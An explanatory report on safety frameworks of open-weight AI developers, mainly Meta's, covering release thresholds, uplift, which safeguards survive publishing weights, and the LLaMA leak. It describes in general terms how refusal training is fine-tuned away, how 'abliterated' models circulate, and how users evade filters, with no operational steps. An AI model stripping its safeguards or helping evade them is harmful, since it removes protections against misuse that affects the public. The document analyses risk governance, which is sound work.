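# Safety Frameworks of Open-Weight AI Developers

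## What safety frameworks and open weights are

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download, run and alter. A safety framework is an AI developer's public statement of which severe dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. Some companies have both. Meta has released weights since its Llama models of 2023 and has had a published framework since February 2025. The combination is awkward because a framework commits the developer to keeping certain risks under control, but nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public.

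### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In training, a program compares each prediction with the text that actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these corrections, the weights hold what the model has learned. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters (here, another word for weights) and uses 42 billion of them for any one piece of text. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the whole model fits in the memory of two linked Apple desktop computers. Most of the expense is in training, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, and copying the trained weights costs almost nothing.

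Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It uses the same procedure on far less data, often a few thousand examples, so it needs only a small fraction of the original computing power. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it writes drafts in the hospital's style. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Meta gave Muse Spark Open an extra round of safety training because its weights were going to be public. But anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away, at a cost Özcan and colleagues describe as minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

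Developers modify open-weight models a great deal, mostly in harmless ways. They have built more than 170,000 derived models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The count comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights.

Publishing weights is the most open way to release a model. A developer can instead keep the model for its own staff, give a few chosen testers access, or sell access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. In all of these cases, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can log and screen requests, close an abuser's account, or quickly replace the model with a safer one.

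When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the necessary hardware can run the model. Many users will still reach it through an interface, but another company will be running it. Muse Spark Open, for example, was available on the day of release from Groq, Together AI and several other hosting firms, as well as for download. Whether a safeguard still applies therefore depends on whether it is part of the weights. Refusal training is part of them, so every operator receives it, though someone can remove it later. A filter that screens requests before they reach the model is a separate program, which each operator can choose whether to install.

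People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and share the code, and use it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has a version for AI that also requires information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled outsider to build something equivalent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases provides the required information about its data.

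Licence terms are the other obstacle to calling a model open source. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the conditions on Muse Spark Open: products must display the words "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and every user must accept a policy on permitted uses. A restriction on use is enough to disqualify a licence as open source. Whether a model is open source matters less for catastrophic risk than it does to programmers, because anyone with the weights can run and retrain the model, whatever the licence terms.

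### The parts of a safety framework

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot to September 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the frameworks of twelve developers. The frameworks have different names and vary considerably in length and firmness, but most have the same components.

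A safety framework first lists the dangers it covers, which are few and extreme. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A revision announced in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) added loss of control, meaning a model that acts on its own in ways people would struggle to stop. Everyday harms such as bias or bad advice fall under other policies.

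For each danger, the developer writes down a threshold in advance. A threshold is a level of risk or ability tied to an action, such as withholding a model from release. Staff then test the model to see whether it has reached the threshold. Some tests are automatic question sets. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help out of the model, and in an uplift study, people attempt a task with and without it. If the results are bad, the developer applies mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk, either by changing the weights or by adding safeguards around them. The developer then decides what to do with the model. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve the release, ask for more testing, or require further mitigations.

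Many of these thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task beyond what they could do with the resources they would otherwise have. For example, a model that can recite a chemistry textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also depends on the person's expertise, because help that a specialist would find trivial may get a novice past the step where novices usually fail.

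Suppose a developer's framework covers cyberattacks, and its threshold is that no released model may more than double the share of untrained people who can break into a well-defended company network. To test a new model, the developer builds a simulated network and recruits 80 volunteers without security training. All of them get a week, an internet connection and the usual free tools, and half also get the model. Four of the 40 volunteers without the model break in, compared with 18 of the 40 with it. The success rate with the model is 45%, four and a half times the 10% rate without it, so the model has crossed the threshold and the developer may not release it as it stands.

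The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and puts a filter in front of the model. A new group of 40 volunteers repeats the test, and 6 succeed. This is 1.5 times the baseline and below the threshold, so the responsible committee approves release through the company's own interface.

If the developer published the weights, any outsider could leave out the filter and fine-tune the refusals away. When the developer's engineers do this, 17 out of 40 volunteers get in. The model therefore fails for an open-weight release, even though it passes for a release that keeps the filter and refusals in place.

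Real decisions are less clear-cut than this invented case, and even here the gap between 4 successes and 6 could easily be luck. Meta conceded in its 2025 framework that the science of evaluation could not yet give definitive numbers for uplift. Experts inside and sometimes outside the company judge whether the uplift is "significant", and senior managers approve the judgement. This leaves the company a lot of discretion, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments across the industry so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

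Residual risk is the risk that remains after the mitigations, and a release decision is supposed to rest on it. In the example it corresponds to the 6 successful volunteers, or to the 17 if the weights are to be public. Residual risk can be large. The Chinese developer Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The test does not measure risk directly, since an attack needs more than one skill, but the cuts removed only 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3.

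### The Seoul commitments

Most existing frameworks date from after the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, at the summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. They included Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. More organisations joined over the following months, according to the update notes to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

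The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also specify what the framework should contain. Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, the signatory promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments also cover assigning responsibility inside the company and reporting publicly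 on their implementation.

Each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, though the signatories agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They may also revise their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. Revisions have been common. For example, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026.

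The commitments mention weights only to call for protecting unreleased ones against theft. They neither discourage publishing weights nor set separate conditions for it. A developer may consider the "deployment context" when it defines a threshold, so it can choose to treat open release more strictly.

The commitments apply to "frontier" models, defined as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models, and Meta copied that wording into its 2025 framework. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models somewhat. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index and found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Read literally, the definition could exempt a developer that stays three months behind, however dangerous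 its model is.

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and presented it as following from the Seoul commitments. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of such documents, named twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025. It also named six organisations that had signed the commitments without publishing a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

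### Who releases weights in late 2026

The leading open-weight developers are now mostly Chinese, though American companies have recently narrowed the gap. In October, Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. Less than seven weeks later, on 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, which took that position in Raschka's comparison. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). When Lambert surveyed the field in mid-October, Mistral and the American start-up Reflection had announced new models but not yet released the weights. Amazon's December comparison groups both companies' models under open weights.

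The last column of the table follows METR's list as of December 2025, so it omits any frameworks published in 2026. A "yes" in that column is weak evidence of quality. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, which had a framework on the list, as well as to DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not.

| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Framework on METR's list (December 2025) |
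|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Company not listed |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | No, although it signed at Seoul |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash (by October 2026) | Company not listed |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | Company not listed |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (December 2026) | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Yes; Meta revised it in April 2026 |
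| Reflection | United States | Beam (announced October 2026) | Company not listed |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra (by December 2026) | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 (announced October 2026) | No, although it signed at Seoul |

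## What a developer loses when it releases weights

Özcan and colleagues write that weights "come with no undo button". Once someone outside the company has a copy, the developer cannot delete it, change it or find out what that person does with it.

After a release, the developer can still publish a corrected version, stop hosting the old one, ask websites to take copies down, or put its next model under a stricter licence. It can also sue people who break the licence, though Özcan and colleagues regard enforcement as weak and cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. These steps work on people who want the newest version or want to stay within the law, but they don't stop someone who keeps an old copy because it lacks the correction.

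Copies also spread beyond the developer's pages. Unsloth, which makes software for running models, hosts a converted copy of Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. If Meta deleted its original, this copy would stay up until Unsloth or Hugging Face removed it, and anyone who had already downloaded either version could still keep it.

A closed service also has irreversible effects, since a user who has already obtained working attack code keeps it. But its developer can still refuse later requests from that user and everyone else, which it can't do when the model runs on other people's machines.

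### Which controls survive publication

| Control | On the developer's own service | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The developer logs requests and looks for signs of abuse | Lost for private copies; outside hosts may monitor their own customers |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off an abuser | Lost; the abuser can run a private copy or change hosts |
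| Rate limits | Each customer can send only so many requests an hour | Lost; the operator's hardware sets the only limit |
| Filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Optional for each operator |
| Patches | The developer replaces the model for everyone at once | The developer can offer a new version, but the old one stays in circulation |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can end only its own hosting |
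| Location blocks | The service refuses connections from certain countries | They can cover the developer's own download page, but not reposted copies |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 revision of its framework, lists five protections for a running service: classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into safe and unsafe), strict rate limits, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging. The firms that host Muse Spark Open could apply all five, but a customer rejected by one firm can try another, or rent computers and run the model without these protections.

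Even on a closed service, people evade these controls by opening new accounts, disguising their location and finding wordings that get past filters. But a developer that releases weights loses the ability to make abuse slow and risky, and to respond when it notices a new trick.

A developer that releases weights also loses a source of information about misuse. If dozens of accounts start asking for the steps of the same attack, a developer that monitors its service may notice before the attack happens. After an open release, it has to rely on reports from hosts, researchers and victims. In its 2025 framework, Meta listed better ways of monitoring open models after release as a subject for future research.

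### Meta's four examples of mitigation

Meta gave four examples of mitigations in its 2025 framework: fine-tuning, misuse filtering and response protocols, sanctions screening and geogating, and staged release. It did not say which would work for a model with public weights, although it intended to keep publishing weights.

Of the four, only fine-tuning leaves a protection in the published weights, and that protection lasts only until someone trains it away. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which are copies with their refusals deliberately removed. These include hundreds made from gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. Someone who wants an unrestricted model can therefore download one without knowing how to fine-tune. Refusal training still stops casual misuse of the original,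 and researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining.

Meta cannot apply misuse filtering or response protocols (procedures for dealing with detected abuse) to a private copy of the model, because both depend on Meta running the service. At its own download page, Meta could still block access by country (geogating) and check users against lists of people and organisations that a government forbids companies to deal with (sanctions screening). But these checks would cover only the first recipient, who could then repost the files for anyone.

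Staged release means giving access to progressively larger groups, in Meta's words "to prepare the external ecosystem". The 2025 framework distinguishes closed deployment inside Meta or its products, limited release to trusted outside partners, and full release. Until full release, Meta can still stop if something goes wrong, and software companies can use the time to fix flaws the model has helped them find.

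*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Meta to mean that it would withhold a dangerous model's weights and provide outside access, if any, only through an API. This reading is sensible because most of the listed mitigations require a hosted service, but Meta did not state it as a rule.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the power to withdraw a model might be worth. Let *p* be the chance that a serious danger is discovered after release, and *H* the harm it would do if nobody withdrew the model. Let *f* be the share of *H* that occurs before the developer of a closed service shuts it off. Harms and benefits are in the same arbitrary units.

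With an open release, nobody can withdraw the model, so the expected harm is *pH*. With a closed release it is *pfH*. The difference is

*pH* − *pfH* = *p*(1 − *f*)*H*.

Suppose *p* is 2%, *H* is 1,000 and *f* is 0.1. The expected harm is 20 for the open release and 2 for the closed one, so open release is better only if its benefit exceeds that of offering the same model as a closed service by more than 18.

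| Change from the starting numbers | Extra benefit that open release needs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| *p* falls to 1% | 9 |
| *p* rises to 5% | 45 |
| *H* falls to 100 | 1.8 |
| *H* rises to 10,000 | 180 |
| *f* rises to 0.5 | 10 |
| *f* rises to 0.9 | 2 |

The answer is proportional to both *p* and *H*. Informed people can easily disagree about *H* by a factor of ten or more, so most of the disagreement about a release will probably come from *H*. Changing *f* alone can only move the answer between 0 and 20.

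The value of *f* depends on how people discover the danger. If a researcher finds it before any criminal does, *f* is close to zero. It may also be small for a wave of automated scams that would otherwise run for months. For a single biological attack, *f* could be close to 1, since most of the harm would be inevitable before anyone traced the attack to a model. Meta's 2025 framework covers only instantaneous or irremediable outcomes, and withdrawal helps against these mainly if a warning comes first.

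The formula leaves out anything a closed service does before the shutdown. Filters and bans may prevent an attack altogether, so the formula probably understates the advantage of staying closed, particularly for sudden catastrophes.

The calculation also omits factors that favour open release. If someone steals the closed weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. A 20% chance of theft before the shutdown would raise the expected harm of the closed release from 2 to 5.6 and lower the required benefit to 14.4. Some of the harm might also happen with a rival's model if the developer released nothing, and that part should not count against the release.

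Open weights also let independent researchers study and stress-test a model directly, and let start-ups, teachers and governments use tools they might otherwise lack, as Petropoulos and colleagues point out. A hospital could run the model on its own machines to look for security holes in its code without sending that code to another company. Much of this counts as extra benefit, but some of it lowers *H*, because prepared defenders suffer less. If open release reduced *H* from 1,000 to 600, the expected harm from open release would be 12, against 2 for the closed service, and the required benefit would be 10.

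No developer can estimate these numbers with much confidence. Meta acknowledges in both versions of its framework that measuring benefits is as imprecise as measuring risks. The structure of the calculation still matters in practice, because a developer can reduce *p* before it releases the weights and can no longer withdraw them.

### Testing, margins and hosted access

A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it, such as scaffolding, which lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Better scaffolding can make the same weights more dangerous. Under both versions of its framework, Meta tests a model with the tools and scaffolding available in the "current ecosystem". That may be enough for a hosted model, since Meta can test again when better tools appear and restrict the service if necessary. Once Meta publishes the weights, people will be able to run the model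 with tools that did not exist when Meta tested it, and Meta will not be able to restrict that use.

A test for open release should estimate how much later tools could add to a model's abilities. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 50 out of 100 attack tasks, and its earlier models each gained about 15 tasks from better tools in the year after release. A new model that completes 40 tasks passes for hosted use. But the developer should expect the model to complete about 55 within a year of an open release, so it should not release the weights. Meta commits in its 2026 framework to training a model in the dangerous subject before publishing its weights, which is one way to look for such hidden ability.

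By the same reasoning, a developer needs a safety margin, because its estimate may be wrong and it cannot correct the release. Meta asks for safe responses to at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse to help with biological weapons, and to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. It may add a margin by raising these figures when the way it deploys a model increases the risk. An open release seems a clear case for raising them.

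Offering hosted access first can also reduce *p*. In the worked example, suppose that six months of hosted use would reveal half of all serious dangers. If six months pass without a discovery, the remaining chance of a danger is about 1%, and the benefit needed to justify opening the weights falls from 18 to about 9. However, this delays the benefits of open weights by six months. The reduction in *p* could also be smaller, because customers of a hosted service usually cannot remove its safeguards and may never trigger the behaviour that a modified copy would show.

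A good safety rating for a hosted model does not carry over to its weights, because any mitigation outside the weights would be missing from a private copy. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its own assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the next version reached the high-risk threshold before mitigations, and Meta released it because several layers of mitigation reduced the risk. Meta's current framework calls for an updated risk report when a closed model becomes an open one.

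Meta has recently offered new models through hosted access first. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company planned to eventually open versions of its new models, after making sure they added no new level of safety risk. On 10 August, Meta announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026), and it published them in October as Muse Spark Open. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would release that model's weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

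### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta would approve applicants case by case. A week later, a link to the whole package appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon posted the model on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. Such requests can get a model removed from a website, but not from thousands of private computers.

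The leak shows a weakness in staged release, which is reversible only if every recipient keeps the files safe. If 100 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A developer can avoid this problem by hosting the model on its own computers, where testers can use it without holding the weights. The leak also left Meta with the drawbacks of both open and restricted release, because anyone willing to ignore the licence could use LLaMA, but law-abiding companies could not build products on it.

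No known catastrophe followed from the early LLaMA models, but they were weak by present standards, so *H* was probably small. Their history is good evidence that a developer cannot recall weights, but poor evidence of what would happen with a much more capable model. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of any open-weight model, though they warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

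### Models that few people can run

A very large model might seem safer to publish because few people own the hardware to run it. Meta's framework allows the company to consider the money and computing power an attacker would need.

Muse Spark Open shows how modest that barrier can be. At one byte per weight it takes up 816 gigabytes, so fitting it on two Apple computers requires Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) reports that one such machine costs $22,299, so the pair costs about $44,600. That price would deter a curious teenager, but not a criminal group that expects to make millions from ransomware, let alone a government. An attacker can also rent suitable computers by the hour.

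Retraining the whole model takes considerably more memory than running it. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory, and the release included software for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Hardware can get more expensive. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that the memory upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the equivalent did in 2025. But the weights will still be available when prices fall, and people keep finding ways to run models with less memory. Unsloth's copy of Muse Spark Open comes in a compressed form that stores most weights in roughly half a byte each, usually with a small loss of quality.

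Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs, can also transfer some of the large model's ability. Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters, from Muse Spark. NVIDIA says Muse Glimmer runs on consumer hardware without a network connection. A distilled model is usually less capable than the original, so a developer would need to test how much dangerous ability remains before relying on size as a safeguard.

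## The release thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would assign each frontier model to one of three risk levels. It would release a moderate-risk model, keep a high-risk model inside the company, and stop developing a critical-risk model.

### From a catastrophic outcome to a test

Meta started with the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to the abilities a model would need to cause them. In one such outcome, attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them. For each outcome, Meta's experts traced its possible causes and wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how a particular kind of attacker might use a model. Some scenarios involve small groups with little skill, and others involve well-funded specialists.

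Meta then identified the enabling capabilities for each scenario, the abilities a model must have for the scenario to work. For the software outcome, the model must be able to reliably find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

Meta tests a model in two stages. It first checks an early version for the enabling capabilities. If the model is weak at them, Meta continues training and checking. If it is strong enough at all of them, Meta simulates the threat scenario to find out whether the model could make it happen. Meta has no fixed pass mark, so experts discuss the evidence and decide. Meta also compares the model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', to work out where it needs closer testing.

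The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected that a model counts only if it has all of the enabling capabilities, so a model that helps with only one important step would be missed. This is partly right, because such a model would not reach the simulation stage, even though attackers can often supply the missing capabilities themselves. For example, one biological scenario requires both doctoral-level knowledge and the ability to explain science to non-experts, and an attacker could use a second model for the explanations. The objection applies less to the high rating, which depends on how much a model helps.

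### The six outcomes

Meta included an outcome only if it met four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a chain of causes leading to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described with existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

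The third criterion applies to the outcome "as described", which includes its scale, the attacker and the cost. Criminals already run elaborate scams with hired staff, but a scam that costs them a tenth as much could still be net new. The fourth criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that society could repair, however large they are. Meta's scam outcome does not clearly meet this criterion, since fraud losses accumulate over months and banks can block some of the payments.

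Six outcomes met the criteria, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons (CB).

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network | The model carries out a whole attack, such as a ransom or the theft of trade secrets, quickly or far more cheaply than criminals-for-hire | Solving hard hacking exercises as well as a professional |
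| Cyber 2: automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, quickly or far more cheaply than criminals-for-hire | Finding and exploiting flaws in large, real programs |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage from long-running scams | The model runs scams from first contact to moving the money, far more cheaply than criminals-for-hire | Completing long tasks with websites and other tools |
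| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain enough knowledge for complex work, or can reliably carry out the laboratory procedures | Doctoral-level knowledge, explained for non-experts |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, to highly skilled people | A well-funded expert group produces a high-impact agent at scale, or makes a medium-impact agent equally dangerous | Doctoral-level knowledge and use of biological design tools |
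| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new properties | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster | Doctoral-level knowledge and use of biological design tools |

Meta left out the detailed steps of each scenario because it was unsure how to balance transparency against security. Still, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Meta and xAI, of twelve developers, had published specific threat scenarios or causal pathways. It also gave Meta the highest score for describing the outcomes it would not tolerate.

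### The three levels

The table below summarises Meta's thresholds.

| Level | Condition | Measure | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
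| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Only a core research team has access, with protection against theft |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with mitigations that suit the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

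Moderate is the lowest risk level, so Meta never certifies a model as safe. If mitigations reduce a high-risk model's uplift enough, its rating drops to moderate and Meta may release it.

At the critical level, Meta pauses development, looks for mitigations, and investigates whether any other barrier could keep the threat scenario from leading to the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a scenario about that barrier to the framework and tests the model again, which can lower the rating to high. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations.

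*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* placed this among the four best commitments to halt development but scored it only 50%. Its reservation was that Meta promises to stop only if a model "uniquely enables" a scenario, which measures the danger relative to what people can already do rather than in absolute terms.

### "Uniquely enable" and "significant uplift"

Meta rates a model critical if it determines that "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model", and calls such a model "an essential controlling factor" in the outcome. Significant uplift is a weaker condition. The model must considerably improve performance on tasks the catastrophe requires, but the attackers might have managed without it.

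Meta gives no formula, but two probabilities can show the difference between uplift and unique enablement. Let *a* be the chance that a group of attackers completes a scenario without the model, and *b* the chance with it. Uplift is *b* − *a*. The model uniquely enables the scenario only if *a* is about zero and *b* is clearly above zero.

Suppose one model raises the chance of a threat scenario being carried out from 30% to 60%, and another raises it from 0% to 10%. The first adds three times as much risk, but under Meta's definitions only the second could be critical, because the scenario could not be carried out without it. The critical level therefore depends on whether a model is indispensable, and a critical model may add less risk than a high-risk one.

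Meta also draws too strong a conclusion from a negative result. It describes each threat scenario as an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, and reasons that if a model does not uniquely enable the scenario, nobody can use the model to reach the catastrophe, because that part of the path is still a barrier. This follows if the model cannot enable the scenario, but not if the model and other tools both can. For example, if the essential part is getting past a company's login system, and both the model and software the attacker already owns can do it, then the model does not uniquely enable the scenario, but the login system does not keep the attacker out.

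The Center for AI Policy found the word "uniquely" unclear for similar reasons. It asked whether a model would count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. The answer depends partly on which existing tools Meta includes in the comparison.

The table also leaves a gap between the two upper levels. A critical model must *uniquely* enable a scenario, but a high-risk model must not enable one at all. Taken literally, these definitions exclude a model that can carry out a scenario that human experts could also carry out. Such a model probably belongs at the high level, since Meta says elsewhere that it defines the high and moderate levels by the amount of uplift.

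Meta's competitors also leave the size of a "significant" uplift to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that all members' thresholds for biological risk use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material".

### A model that halves the time

Suppose a new model helps professional hackers look for flaws in a popular web browser. A skilled team normally needs eight weeks to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. With the model, the team needs four. The hackers still direct the work, and they would have succeeded without the model.

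The closest threat scenario is Cyber 2's, in which a model finds and exploits flaws automatically. This model cannot do that, so it is not critical, but it considerably speeds up tasks required for the Cyber 2 outcome. If Meta's experts and senior managers consider the speed-up significant, the model is high-risk, and Meta keeps it within a core research team while working on mitigations.

Other companies have tried to quantify this judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 trial version of OpenAI's framework, under which a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, for unknown reasons. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. Meta could still rate the invented model high-risk,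 even though it would fall just short of OpenAI's old figure and, if wages are the main cost, far short of Magic's.

A few changes to the facts would change the rating:

- If the model saves the team only two days out of eight weeks, the uplift is probably insignificant. The model is moderate and Meta may release it.
- If refusal training and a filter reduce the saving from four weeks to two days, the model is moderate on Meta's own service. It remains high-risk for an open-weight release, because users could remove both protections.
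- If the model finds and exploits such flaws overnight, without human help and for a few hundred dollars, it carries out the Cyber 2 scenario. If no other tool can do this and Meta has no adequate mitigation, the model is critical and development stops.
- If Meta then discovers that browser makers can fix these flaws before attackers use them, a barrier to the catastrophe remains. Meta would add a scenario about overcoming that barrier, and the model could move down to high.

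The wording of a threat scenario can affect the rating as much as the model's ability does. In the CB 3 scenario, a group develops a new biological agent "meaningfully" faster. If a model cut the time from six years to three, that saving alone would fulfill the scenario, and the rating would be critical if the group could not have achieved it without the model. The same halving of time therefore leads to a high rating in one field and a critical rating in another.

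Deadlines create a similar difficulty. Suppose the browser maker plans to replace the vulnerable part of its program in six weeks. The hackers would be two weeks late without the model and two weeks early with it, so they could carry out this attack only with the model. Meta could still rate the model high, because the Cyber 2 scenario requires automation. But almost any saving of time or money will make an attack possible for some attacker with the right deadline or budget, so the line between "helpful" and "indispensable" depends on the attacker, time and cost that Meta writes into each scenario.

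### Outcomes compared with capabilities

Most other developers base their thresholds on capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as abilities, chosen in advance, that a developer considers grounds for requiring additional safety measures. For example, a developer might decide that any model able to find serious flaws in well-protected software needs stronger safeguards.

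Meta's main objection is that the same ability can be useful or harmful. A model that finds software flaws can help a browser maker fix them or help a criminal break in. Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone", which might lead it to hold back a useful model that posed no catastrophic danger. A model's skill at finding flaws therefore calls for more testing, but its rating depends on whether attackers could use that skill to cause one of the six outcomes.

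Meta also expected outcomes to stay relevant longer than capabilities. A hacking exercise that is difficult one year may be easy the next, but society will still want to prevent the theft of a company's secrets. Finally, Meta hoped a short list of outcomes would focus its effort on the most urgent dangers.

These are good reasons to think about outcomes, but Meta differs less from other companies than it seems to. METR counts Meta among nine developers with capability thresholds, and Meta looks for particular abilities in its first round of tests. Researchers also disagree about how to classify Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, which refers to uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". Jackson and colleagues list it as a capability threshold, while Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, call it outcome-oriented. They point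 out that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because the ability might not yet cause enough harm.

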